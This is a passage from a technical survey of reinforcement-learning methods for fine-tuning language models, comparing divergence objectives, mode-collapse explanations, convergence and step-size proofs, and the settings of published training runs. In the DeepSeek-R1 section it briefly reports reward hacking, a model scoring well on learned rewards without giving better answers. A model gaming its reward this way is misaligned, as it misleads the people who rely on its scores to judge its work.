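| Method | Target | Loss | Who generates responses | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional policy gradient | base model without wrong answers | forward KL | current policy | correct minimiser |
| Its f-divergence version | any chosen q | D_f(π‖q) | current policy | correct minimiser |
| FlowRL | reference × exp(βr) | squared log-probability error | recent policy | reverse-KL gradient, for the basic loss and fresh responses |
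| Distribution Matching Policy Optimization | reference × exp(r/α) | bound on forward KL | frozen recent copy | correct minimiser of the exact forward KL |
| Mean-reward regression | previous policy, cautiously reweighted | squared log-probability error | previous policy | exact minimiser; improvement per round, up to an error |
| f-GRPO | above-average responses | variational f-divergence | previous policy | improvement in each exact round |

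### Two good answers and a policy too small for both

Most of these results assume that the policy class contains the target. Suppose a prompt asks for one of the two largest cities in the United States, and the first token is *New* or *Los* and the second is *York* or *Angeles*. New York and Los Angeles earn a reward of 1, while New Angeles and Los York earn 0. The reference policy gives all four responses the same probability. With β = 0.25, the target gives New York and Los Angeles a probability of 0.491 each.

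If the policy chooses its second token without seeing the first, it has only two parameters, the probabilities x of *New* and z of *York*. It cannot represent a target in which the second token depends on the first.

Minimising forward KL makes the policy match how often each token appears under the target. Each token appears half the time, so x = z = 0.5 and half of the responses name cities that do not exist.

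Minimising the reverse KL is equivalent to maximising the penalised reward, which is (xz + (1 − x)(1 − z))/β plus the entropies of the two token choices. At an optimum, x = z and log(x/(1 − x)) = (2x − 1)/β. For β = 0.25, the optima are x = 0.979 and, by symmetry, x = 0.021. The table shows the first.

| Policy | New York | Los Angeles | Mixtures | Expected reward | KL(q‖π) | KL(π‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
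| Target | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Best under forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Best under reverse KL | 0.958 | 0.0005 | 0.042 | 0.96 | 3.09 | 0.67 |

Minimising forward KL gives a policy that still produces both cities but loses half of the reward. Minimising reverse KL preserves the reward, but the policy almost never produces Los Angeles. If training starts from the policy in the last row and minimises forward KL, the loss falls from 3.09 to 0.60 while expected reward falls from 0.96 to 0.50. Forward KL is convex in the two log-odds here, so one could prove that exact gradient descent converges to the minimiser, even though doing so roughly halves the reward.

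The direction of KL does not settle the matter alone. If β is above 0.5, reverse KL also ends at x = 0.5.

### Whether the objective itself causes mode collapse

A transformer does see its earlier tokens and could represent this target easily. For such flexible models, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that lost diversity comes from the target, so that even perfect optimisation would not prevent it. For any two responses to a prompt, the reweighted target satisfies

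log(q(y₁)/q(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If the reference policy finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is about 10⁴³ times as probable under the target. If their rewards are equal, the second term disappears, so a correct answer that is 15 times as probable as another under the reference policy is still 15 times as probable under the target, whatever β is. Replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the target's formula but not this ratio.

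*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this with a corollary that the regularised optimum "cannot collapse". The corollary shows only that every response keeps a probability above zero, which could be as small as 10⁻⁴³. GX-Chen and colleagues, by contrast, call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability.

Their remedy raises the reward of each good but rare response by β times the log of how many times more common the most common good response is. In the 15-to-1 case with β = 0.04, a bonus of 0.11 makes the two equally likely. In their experiments, this improved diversity without reducing quality, for both language models and molecule-design models. Taken literally, though, the new target is uniform over all good responses and has the same surplus of strange text as the exact f-GRPO solution.

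The argument is convincing for unequal rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, it explains why training does not spread probability to rare solutions, but not why diversity falls below the base model's. With a fixed KL penalty, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts cannot fall on any prompt. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that this chance frequently does fall in practice. If it falls under a fixed KL penalty, training has not reached the optimum. Without a penalty, every distribution over correct answers is optimal, and the one training reaches depends on the path it takes.

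Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, which penalises a policy for producing outputs the target rules out but hardly penalises it for missing some that the target allows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty only opposes, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. In the ICLR 2026 abstract of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues give the divergence a larger role than before, saying that the regulariser determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

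An experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues helps to distinguish between these explanations. They trained a 7B theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. They kept the filtered base model as the target and varied only the divergence, from forward KL to nearly reverse KL. Versions close to forward KL solved the most problems within 256 attempts, while versions close to reverse KL succeeded most often on the first attempt. All of these divergences have the same minimiser, so the policies would have been identical if training had reached it.

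## Convergence proofs for training that starts from a pretrained model

Most proofs for divergence-matching objectives assume that training reaches the minimiser. Whether gradient steps reach it in a reasonable time depends on where they start, and language-model training starts from a base model that can already solve some of the problems. Standard theory makes little use of this. Many guarantees assume a uniform initial policy, and others depend on the smallest probability that an optimal action has at any point during training, which nobody knows in advance. In November 2026 Huang and colleagues aimed instead to bound the amount of training needed in terms of the base model's quality.

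### Response coverage

Response coverage amounts to the number of attempts that a policy needs on average to produce an optimal response:

C(π) = E[1/π(Y*ₓ|x)], with x from the prompt distribution.

Y*ₓ is the set of responses that earn the highest reward available on prompt x. The best possible coverage is 1. Hard prompts dominate the average. For example, a base model that succeeds half the time on 95% of prompts and once in a thousand attempts on the other 5% has a coverage of about 52, although its average success rate is 0.475.

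Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The probability that it fails to return an optimal response is at most C/N, where C is the coverage. With a coverage of 20, drawing 200 responses per prompt succeeds at least 90% of the time without any training. Huang and colleagues treat this as the standard to meet. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if it satisfies the polynomial limits on samples and gradient steps given earlier.

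### Reward can rise while the best response disappears

REINFORCE does not meet this standard. For every target error ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt, rewards between 0 and 1, and a base model with a coverage of at most 6. Gradients are exact, every response has its own parameter, and the learning rate can be any constant up to 1/5. Even under these favourable conditions, the policy's coverage reaches a value exponential in 1/√ε before the policy settles within ε of the optimum. Settling takes a number of steps at least proportional to that value, whereas best-of-N solves the same problem with a handful of samples.

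A simplified example shows how this can happen. Response *a* has reward 1, response *b* has reward 0.95, and many thousands of wrong responses have reward 0. The base model gives *a* a probability of 0.2 and *b* a probability of 0.4, and spreads the remaining 0.4 over the wrong responses. Its expected reward J is 0.58. Each gradient step changes a response's parameter in proportion to π(y)(r(y) − J), which is 0.084 for *a* and 0.148 for *b*. The parameter of *b* rises faster because *b* is more common, and its lead grows as *b* becomes more common. Both *a* and the wrong responses lose probability to *b*.

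Expected reward rises steadily from 0.58 to 0.95 while the probability of *a* drops to 0.00002. The advantage of *a* over *b* begins to matter only when almost no wrong responses remain, and by then the policy produces *a* so rarely that the parameter for *a* hardly moves. The table shows how the result depends on the difference in reward between *a* and *b*, with a learning rate of 0.2.

| Reward gap between *a* and *b* | Lowest probability of *a* | Coverage at that point | Steps to get there |
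|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.075 | 13 | hundreds |
| 0.05 | 0.00002 | 49,000 | over 2 million |
| 0.02 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁶ | about 10¹⁹ |

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. When the ratio of *a*'s probability to *b*'s has fallen by a factor of F, a penalty of weight τ raises the score of *a* relative to *b* by τ log F. For τ = 0.01, this equals the reward gap of 0.05 only once F reaches about 150. A much stronger penalty would act sooner, but it would keep the policy too close to the base model to come within ε of the best reward, so τ can be at most of order ε. A rough calculation for this example shows that, however small the reward gap, the penalty stops the fall once log F is of order 1/√τ. With τ proportional to ε, this gives the theorem's exponential in 1/√ε.

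Earlier lower bounds relied on a poor starting policy, noisy gradients or shared parameters. The new bound relies on none of these, and Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in realistic training because the construction is so simple. But the construction needs a response like *b*, which is good but not optimal. If a checking program gives only rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt equals the probability of an optimal response, so one cannot rise while the other falls. Partial credit, format bonuses and learned reward models all create responses like *b*.

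Even with rewards of 0 and 1, expected reward can still improve while coverage worsens when prompts share weights. Suppose training raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 on nine tenths of the prompts and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01 on the rest. Expected reward rises from 0.46 to 0.81, while coverage worsens from 2.8 to 11. The lower bound does not apply here because it is for a single prompt.

### Resetting the reference in every round

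The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to replace the reference policy with the most recent policy again and again. They call the general scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. Each round t has two parts:

1. Make the current policy πₜ the reference. This sets a target proportional to πₜ(y|x) exp(ηr(x, y)), the exact maximiser of expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from πₜ.
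2. Run an inner loop of gradient steps that brings the next policy πₜ₊₁ close to this target.

A small η means a strong penalty and a target near the reference. With a fixed reference, η must be of order 1/ε, or the policy cannot move far enough from the base model. If the reference is reset during training, η can stay at about 1 because many small moves add up.

If every round ends exactly at its target, the scheme is mirror descent over whole responses, and the shortfall after t rounds is at most log C/(ηt), where C is the base model's coverage. The proof sums logarithms over the rounds, like the earlier one for the natural policy gradient. On one prompt, η times the shortfall after a round is at most that round's increase in the log-probability of an optimal response. These increases total at most log(1/p₀), where p₀ is the base model's probability of an optimal response. Reward never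 falls between rounds, so the last shortfall is no larger than the average one. The bound then follows by averaging over prompts, since the average of log(1/p₀) is at most log C.

The probability of an optimal response never decreases along this path, so coverage cannot collapse.

The main theorem allows for inexact rounds. Suppose that in each of T rounds the new policy satisfies

KL(πₜ₊₁‖target) ≤ 1/(64 C T² log(eT)).

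For any sequence of policies that meets the tolerance, including transformer policies, the theorem guarantees a final shortfall of at most log(2C)/(ηT), almost the same as with exact updates. It also guarantees that, on most prompts, every policy in the run produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did.

### How accurate each round must be

Suppose the base model solves each prompt with probability 0.05, so its coverage is 20. Rewards are 0 or 1, η = 1 and the permitted error is 0.1.

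The number of rounds is log(40)/0.1, rounded up to 37. The tolerance for each round is 1/(64 × 20 × 37² × 4.61), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation between each policy and its target is therefore at most 0.00025. Before the first update, the KL from the target is 0.032, so the inner loop has to reduce it by a factor of about 260,000. With exact updates, six rounds would be enough.

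For T = 37 rounds, the coverage guarantee holds on at least 77% of prompts. Raising that to 90% would take about 26 billion rounds, because the excluded fraction shrinks only as 1/√log(eT). A shortfall guarantee bounds only the average over prompts, so a run can satisfy the theorem while its results on some prompts get worse.

For PPO-NoClip, the simplest algorithm in the paper, the number of inner steps per round in the analysis is on the order of one divided by the tolerance. Here that is eight million steps per round and 300 million in total, ignoring the constants and logarithms that the bound omits. Huang and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps in the inner loop, and suggest solving each round more thoroughly. However, their tolerance is a sufficient condition, and the paper does not show that a looser tolerance fails. The tolerance is set for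 the worst case, in which errors always fall on the optimal responses and compound from round to round.

### What the penalty does and what clipping does

PPO-NoClip draws one batch per round from πₜ and reuses it for all the inner steps. It corrects for the policy's drift from πₜ with unclipped importance ratios of whole responses, and it penalises KL from πₜ. To bound the number of gradient steps, Huang and colleagues assume a linear softmax policy. Every response has a fixed vector of d features, its log-probability is a weighted sum of those features plus a normalising constant, and training changes only the weights. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so the policy class contains the target of every round.

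Expected reward is not a concave function of the weights even in this simple model, so gradient ascent can stall. But within a round, the remaining shortfall is at most half the slope towards the target, multiplied by the largest ratio of the target's probabilities to the current policy's. A strong penalty limits that ratio. Let B be the largest feature norm times the norm of the reward weights. During the inner loop, the ratio of target to policy stays below exp(4ηB), and the importance ratio stays below exp(8ηB). With η = 1/B, these limits are about 55 and 2,981, whatever the target error ε. With a fixed reference, η would have to be about 1/ε. For ε = 0.1 and B = 1, the first limit would then be exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too loose to rule out the plateaus that follow a coverage collapse.

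The same argument works if the algorithm draws fresh responses at every inner step and needs no importance ratios. The reference's role in keeping optimisation in a region where gradients are informative is therefore separate from correcting for stale data.

PPO-Lite adds PPO's clipping to the reward term and keeps the KL penalty. With rewards between −R and R, the ratio of the target to the reference lies between exp(−2ηR) and exp(2ηR). Huang and colleagues clip at these values, which give the narrowest interval guaranteed to leave the target unclipped. A stronger penalty means a narrower interval. In their analysis, clipping limits how much a single response with a huge ratio can contribute to the estimated objective, so the required batch size depends on the interval and not on how large the ratios become. This allows a bound on the number of samples needed for general policy classes,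 provided that they contain every target.

There is no matching bound on the number of gradient steps. The proof assumes that the inner loop nearly maximises the clipped objective, which has kinks at the edges of the clipping interval. For linear softmax policies, the penalty already keeps the ratios bounded, so clipping adds no theoretical benefit. It is not known whether clipping without a penalty can preserve coverage. This matters because many training recipes clip but have no KL penalty.

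With η = 1/R, the interval runs from 0.14 to 7.4. It applies to the ratio of a whole response, which is the product of its token ratios, whereas PPO's usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2 applies to each token. Eleven tokens at 1.2 are enough to exceed 7.4, and nine at 0.8 fall below 0.14, so a run can keep every token ratio within PPO's limits and still be far outside the range in the theorem. If all the tokens of a 4,096-token response had the same ratio, it could be at most 1.0005. Real token ratios move in both directions and partly cancel, but even if their logarithms were independent with mean zero, the standard deviation per token would have to stay below about 0.016 to keep the response within the interval 95% of the time.

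### Bounds for the regression methods

The Kimi developers' method, which fits log-probability ratios to rewards and replaces the normalising constant with the mean reward, also resets its reference in every round. Huang and colleagues call their version KimiPO and split its loss into the squared error that they want to minimise and an extra term proportional to the square of KL(πₜ‖π). The extra term pulls the policy back towards the reference, which is another way to describe the extra caution that Xu and colleagues found. The resulting bias in the squared error grows as η⁴, so KimiPO needs a smaller η, of the order of √ε, and more rounds. However, its loss is convex in the weights of a linear softmax policy, whereas the PPO-NoClip objective is well behaved only near the reference.

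Estimating the normalising constant from samples removes the need for a small η but takes about 1/ε responses per prompt. This version needs fewer gradient steps than KimiPO by a factor of 1/√ε, but more responses by the same factor.

Rebel-OnPolicy avoids the problem by drawing two responses to each prompt and fitting the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. The normalising constant cancels because it is the same for both responses. The loss is then a convex quadratic function of the weights, with its minimum exactly at the target.

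The table gives the bounds without constants and logarithms. C is the base model's coverage.

| Algorithm | η | Gradient steps | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | 1/B | CB³/ε³ | d × CB³/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | 1/R | no bound | CR³/ε³ × log(number of policies) |
| KimiPO | about √ε/(C^(1/4) B^(3/2)) | C^(5/4) B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | d × C^(5/4) B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | log(2C)/(2B) | CB³/ε³ | CB³/ε³ |

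The logarithms and the constant of 64 omitted from CB³/ε³ make the bound much larger. For PPO-NoClip in the example above, CB³/ε³ is 20,000 if B = 1, but the estimate calculated from the tolerance itself was 300 million steps, about 15,000 times as many.

B can also be large. If a correct proof and a wrong one differ by a single sign, their features may be almost identical while their rewards differ by 1. If those features have norm 1 and lie 0.01 apart, B is at least 100 and B³ is at least a million.

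Online variants of direct preference optimisation can use nearly the same pairwise loss as Rebel-OnPolicy, but with the base model instead of πₜ in the log-ratio. This change gives the same solution as a fixed KL penalty, and Huang and colleagues warn that such methods are prone to the same collapse.

The paper states three main limits to its results. The complete guarantees cover only linear softmax policies. The theory treats a whole response as a single action, although real responses vary in length and their ratios can be enormous. It also covers only one-shot tasks, not agents that interact with an environment over many rounds. In addition, the scheme keeps the prompts, the reward and η constant while the reference changes.

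### A threshold for the step size

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, use no reference policy and ask how large a gradient step can be. Their rewards are 0 or 1, and their main analysis follows the success rate J on one prompt. Let g⁺ be the average gradient of log π over correct responses and g⁻ the average over wrong ones. They call g⁺ − g⁻ the gradient gap. The policy gradient is J(1 − J) times this gap, so the gradient can be tiny when J is near 0 or 1 even if the gap is large.

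Suppose an update moves the weights a distance s in some direction, and let Δ be the component of the gradient gap in that direction. The log-odds of success, log(J/(1 − J)), then change by sΔ, with an error of at most (L + 8G²)s². Here G bounds the size of the gradient of a response's log-probability, and L bounds how fast that gradient changes with the weights. If s is at most Δ/(2(L + 8G²)), the log-odds increase by at least sΔ/2. Raising J from 0.05 to 0.9 increases the log-odds by 5.1, so with steps this small, J is guaranteed to reach 0.9 once the products sΔ add up to 10.3.

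If these products and the squared step sizes both have finite sums, J stays below 1 forever. This generalises the earlier two-response example, in which halving the learning rate at every step left J at 0.62.

Steps that are too long can lower the success rate, not just stall it. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which the update direction is always right, but above a certain step size the success rate falls at every step and tends to zero. This happens because each step changes the weights of different wrong responses by different amounts. Suppose that a step of length s multiplies the weight of every correct response by exp(0.1s), half of the wrong responses by exp(s) and the other half by exp(−s), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The average log-weight of wrong responses does not change, so Δ is 0.1. At s = 0.1 the odds of success rise by 0.5%. At s = 1 they fall by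 28%, because the wrong responses that gain weight gain far more than the others lose. The odds stay the same at about s = 0.2.

Counting tokens shows how the limit depends on length. If G and L apply to single tokens, treating the response as one unit gives a safe step that shrinks with the square of the maximum length. Suk and Duan improve this to a linear dependence and show by another construction that it is essentially the best possible. Leaving out constants, and assuming that the gradients change slowly, the safe step is

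s ≲ Δ(1 − J)/T,

where T is the typical response length.

GRPO divides by the length of each response and by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with a constant learning rate its step is proportional to Δ√(J(1 − J))/T. This scales correctly with length, but the ratio of the actual step to the safe one grows as √(J/(1 − J)). A learning rate that is exactly at the limit when J = 0.5 is therefore three times too high at 0.9 and ten times too high at 0.99. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits both divisions, so its step is proportional to ΔJ(1 − J). This step stays within the limit as J approaches 1, but if responses grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens during training, the learning rate should fall to a quarter.

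Suk and Duan suggest that GRPO's overshoot explains why success rates often level off below 100%. This is a hypothesis, because the factor 1 − J appears only in the condition that guarantees convergence, and their failure construction does not reproduce it. Nobody knows G and L for a transformer, so the threshold shows how the learning rate should change with length and success rate but does not give its value. An update that helps some prompts in a batch may also harm others, which Suk and Duan name as a problem for future work.

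They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO separately on three sets of maths problems. Accuracy rose with the running sum of sΔ roughly as the theory predicts. But they estimated Δ from the size of the GRPO gradient using the theory's own formula, and did not compare different step sizes on the same data. The runs are consistent with the relation between alignment and accuracy but do not test the threshold.

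### GRPO's success rate from round to round

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, takes the opposite approach and removes the gradient steps. Every round ends at the exact maximiser of GRPO's objective over all distributions, without clipping and with a fixed reference. Rewards are again 0 or 1. After GRPO's standardisation, a correct response scores 1/σ more than a wrong one, where σ = √(p(1 − p)) and p is the success rate of the previous policy. The new success rate p′ on a prompt satisfies

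log-odds(p′) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/(βσ).

The formula in the paper adds a small constant under the square root to keep σ away from zero.

The last term is always positive, so the success rate in every round, and at any fixed point of the recursion, exceeds the reference policy's. Mroueh proves that GRPO amplifies success in this sense. The formula still allows the rate to drop from one round to the next, as it does in the earlier example with β = 2 and a reference success rate of 0.01. In later rounds of that example the swings shrink, and the rate settles at about 0.07. Mroueh proves convergence only for starting points near a fixed point, and only if β exceeds about |2p* − 1|/(2σ*) there. In the example, this threshold is 1.7.

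Another theorem allows for error in each round. If the total variation distance between the actual policy and the exact one grows each round by increments with a finite sum δ*, the success rate ends within 2δ* of the fixed point. For the sum to stay finite as rounds continue, the error added per round must shrink towards zero, and Mroueh does not show that gradient steps achieve this.

In an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, training improved success rates far less than the recursion predicts. With β = 0.1, training on the GSM8K set of school maths problems raised the average success rate on test questions from 21% to 37.5%. At this β, the last term of the recursion is never below about 20, so after one exact round the success rate should exceed 99.999% on every prompt that the reference solves at least once in a thousand attempts. Part of the difference arises because the recursion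 applies to prompts used in training, whereas the test questions were new. Mroueh found that the distance to the predicted fixed points shrank and then stopped shrinking, and attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors. Success rates rose quickly on some prompts and oscillated on others, much as in the theory, and hardly changed on prompts that the base model never solved.

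The recursion also shows that the policy can reach the optimum under a strong penalty if the reference is reset a few times. With β = 2 and a fixed reference, the success rate rises from 0.01 and settles at 0.07. Resetting the reference each time the rate settles raises it to 0.20, 0.41 and 0.67 in successive stages, and it approaches 1 in the stage after that.

### Responses from an older policy

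Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, extend the analysis to stale data. Updating the software that generates responses is slow for large models, so they update it only every few steps. Let μ be the resulting rollout policy, πₖ the current policy and σ the standard deviation of rewards under μ. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove for each prompt that

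J(π) − J(πₖ) ≥ L(π) − 2((1 − σ)/σ) TV(π, μ) − 2 TV(πₖ, μ),

where L is the expected GRPO advantage under π. The last term is the price of staleness. The factor (1 − σ)/σ is 1 at a success rate of 0.5 and 9 at 0.01, and it tends to infinity as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. Mroueh and colleagues see in this a reason to drop prompts on which all responses are right or all are wrong.

They conclude that maximising the right side improves the policy as long as the rollout policy stays close to the current one. The inequality is true, but it does not support that conclusion. L equals (J(π) − J(μ))/σ, and J(π) − J(μ) is at most TV(π, μ), so the first two terms sum to at most (2σ − 1)/σ times TV(π, μ). For rewards between 0 and 1, σ never exceeds one half, so this sum is never positive, and the last term only lowers it. Apart from a negligible effect of the constant that stabilises σ, the bound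 therefore cannot guarantee that any update improves the policy, whether the data is fresh or stale.

The experiments are better evidence for using older responses, because GRPO with a lagging rollout policy performed as well as or significantly better than GRPO with fresh responses.

### Where the analyses agree

| Analysis | Rewards | How a round ends | Reference | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
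| Huang and colleagues | any bounded | within a small KL of its target | reset every round | near-optimal reward at a cost polynomial in coverage |
| Suk and Duan | 0 or 1 | after one gradient step | none | convergence below a step-size limit, possible collapse above it |
| Mroueh | 0 or 1 | at the exact maximiser | fixed | success rate above the reference's |
| Mroueh and colleagues | between 0 and 1 | anywhere | reset between stages in the algorithm, absent from the bound | a lower bound on the change in reward |

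The results on the reference policy are compatible. A fixed reference suffices in Mroueh's theorem because the theorem assumes that the optimisation problem in every round is solved, while the lower bound of Huang and colleagues concerns how many gradient steps solving it can take. Suk and Duan prove convergence without any reference, which is also consistent with the lower bound because the collapse in the lower bound's construction cannot occur with a single prompt and rewards of 0 and 1. For graded rewards, only the analysis with resets gives a guarantee that depends on the base model's coverage.

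"Step size" means different things in these papers. In the scheme with resets, η sets how far each round's target lies from the reference, and the learning rate is a separate setting of the inner loop. Suk and Duan limit the learning rate itself. Both analyses require smaller gradient steps on longer responses. In the linear model, the safe learning rate is inversely proportional to the square of the largest distance between two responses' features, so if features add up over tokens, it is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the length. In the token-level analysis, it only has to fall in inverse proportion to the length. The scheme with resets keeps its settings constant throughout training, while the token-level condition makes GRPO's safe learning rate shrink as the success rate approaches 1.

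## What published training runs change as they go

Most proofs keep every setting constant, or change one by a fixed rule. Developers of large models usually keep the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, but they often change the reference policy, the prompts, the reward or the length limit, sometimes on a schedule and sometimes because training has started to go wrong. Huang and colleagues observe that the recipes for leading open models show little consensus, even on which objective to optimise.

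### Runs that replace the reference policy

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. The run lasted 10,400 gradient steps, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so it used 26 references. Each round of generation produced 8,192 responses, enough for 16 gradient steps. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length jumped. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

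Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's resets as an example of the scheme they analyse, but their theorem also requires each round to end very close to its target, and R1-Zero's rounds did not. The run's KL coefficient was only 0.001. By Mroueh's formula for rewards of 0 and 1, a round that reached its target exactly with this coefficient would make success practically certain on any prompt that the reference ever solves. Accuracy was still rising after thousands of steps, so a round of 400 steps cannot have come near that target.

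DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, in alternating stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The first reinforcement-learning stage added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. In the second reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek used general prompts and learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without giving better answers. The objective J therefore changed between the two stages and again within the second.

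The developers also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 for the second stage, which concentrates probability on the likelier tokens. In the earlier example, the token probabilities change from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The rollout policy moves by a total variation of 0.10 in that context without any gradient step.

R1 used very loose clipping in its first stage, with ε = 10. The interval runs from −9 to 11, but only the upper limit can act because a probability ratio is never negative. Even if every ratio stayed inside this interval, the total variation between the old and new policies in a context could reach 0.91, compared with 0.10 for the usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2. DeepSeek found that a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could cause instability.

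NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps. A companion report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes eight successive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team did a hard reset, making a recent policy the new reference and restarting the optimiser. Between runs, the team also added instruction-following prompts, penalised responses that failed to end, raised the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32 and later lowered it again, and doubled the length limit to 16,000 tokens.

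*Scaling Up RL* and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) both give the usual explanation for such resets: the KL from a fixed reference grows until the penalty dominates the loss. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's penalty strength of β = 0.0001. By the survey's gradient formula, the penalty changes a token's weight by β(π_ref/π − 1), whereas standardised advantages are around 1 in size. On a single token, the penalty can therefore match the reward only if the token has become about ten thousand times less likely than under the reference. A few such tokens might explain the sudden KL spikes that NVIDIA's team saw, but probably not a general stall.

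Restarting the optimiser may also have mattered. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size. Just after a restart it has seen only one gradient, so the first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate. A hard reset therefore combines a new reference with a burst of larger steps, and this run can't separate their effects. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides independent evidence that the reference itself matters. In its controlled comparison, gradually weakening the penalty helped, but not as much as resets.

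Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, reset both the reference and the optimiser in every iteration. They used the squared loss with the mean reward, which makes their run the closest of these to an algorithm with a convergence theorem, KimiPO, as analysed by Huang and colleagues. That analysis, however, holds the prompts and the reward constant. Du and colleagues added a length penalty only after an initial phase, moved from easy prompts to hard ones, sampled prompts more often if the model kept failing them, and trained with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

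Kimi K2's training kept the squared loss. For pretraining, *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced MuonClip, a more stable version of the Muon optimiser, which adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has a similar size in every direction. Bounds on the steps of plain gradient ascent do not apply to Muon or AdamW. According to *kimi K2*, a summary on aman.ai, the reinforcement-learning stage also penalised long outputs, added a loss to preserve knowledge from pretraining and lowered the sampling temperature over time.

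### Runs without a reference policy

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. It also raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.28, leaving the lower limit at 0.8. Under a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Finally, the algorithm discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and draws more until the batch is full. The Allen Institute for AI made the same three changes when training Olmo 3 (2025).

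The prompt filter mainly changes the size of the step, although it looks like a change to J. The discarded prompts add nothing to the gradient, so removing them leaves its average direction the same. Averaging over only the remaining prompts makes the gradient longer, by a factor of 2.4 if 41% of the responses remain, as in one of NVIDIA's runs. The filter therefore works like a learning-rate schedule that depends on the success rate, although AdamW's rescaling undoes much of this effect.

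A filter that remembers past results changes J. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, permanently remove a prompt once the policy has solved it in at least 90% of attempts. If the policy later gets worse on that prompt, training no longer corrects it. They developed their recipe, ScaleRL, through experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL does not confine updates to a trust region. It has no KL penalty, and its loss, CISPO, caps the importance ratio that multiplies each token's gradient but never sets the gradient to zero.

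ScaleRL also generates responses without pausing. After each gradient step, the training machines send new weights to the generating machines, which use them to continue unfinished responses. The training machines wait if they get eight steps ahead. A single response may therefore contain tokens from several successive policies, whereas the improvement theorems compare the new policy with a single rollout policy.

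*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company Upstage, describes a system that also updates weights in the middle of a response. Short responses finish first, so a batch of the first responses to arrive would contain too many short ones, at least early in training, and would not be a fair sample from any policy. The developers therefore sort finished responses by length and draw from the whole range, taking the oldest first. This corrects the mix among finished responses but cannot include those still in progress.

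The table sets five recipes against the assumptions in the proofs.

| Setting | *DeepSeek-R1* | *Scaling Up RL* | Du and colleagues | *DAPO* | Khatri and colleagues | Assumption met or broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 10⁻⁶ after warm-up | 5 × 10⁻⁷ after warm-up | constant: met; lower for longer responses: broken |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.0001 | within the squared loss | none | none | strong enough to stay near the reference: broken by four |
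| Reference | replaced every 400 steps | replaced after drops or plateaus | replaced every iteration | none | none | regular resets: met by two; nearly exact rounds: not shown |
| Clipping | ε = 10 in R1's first stage | 0.8 to 1.4 | none | 0.8 to 1.28 | cap on the gradient weight | small divergence in every context: not enforced |
| Gradient steps per batch | 16 | 4 | – | 16 | 1 | constant number: met by four |
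| Staleness, at most | 15 | 3 | – | 15 | 8 | single rollout policy: broken by ScaleRL |
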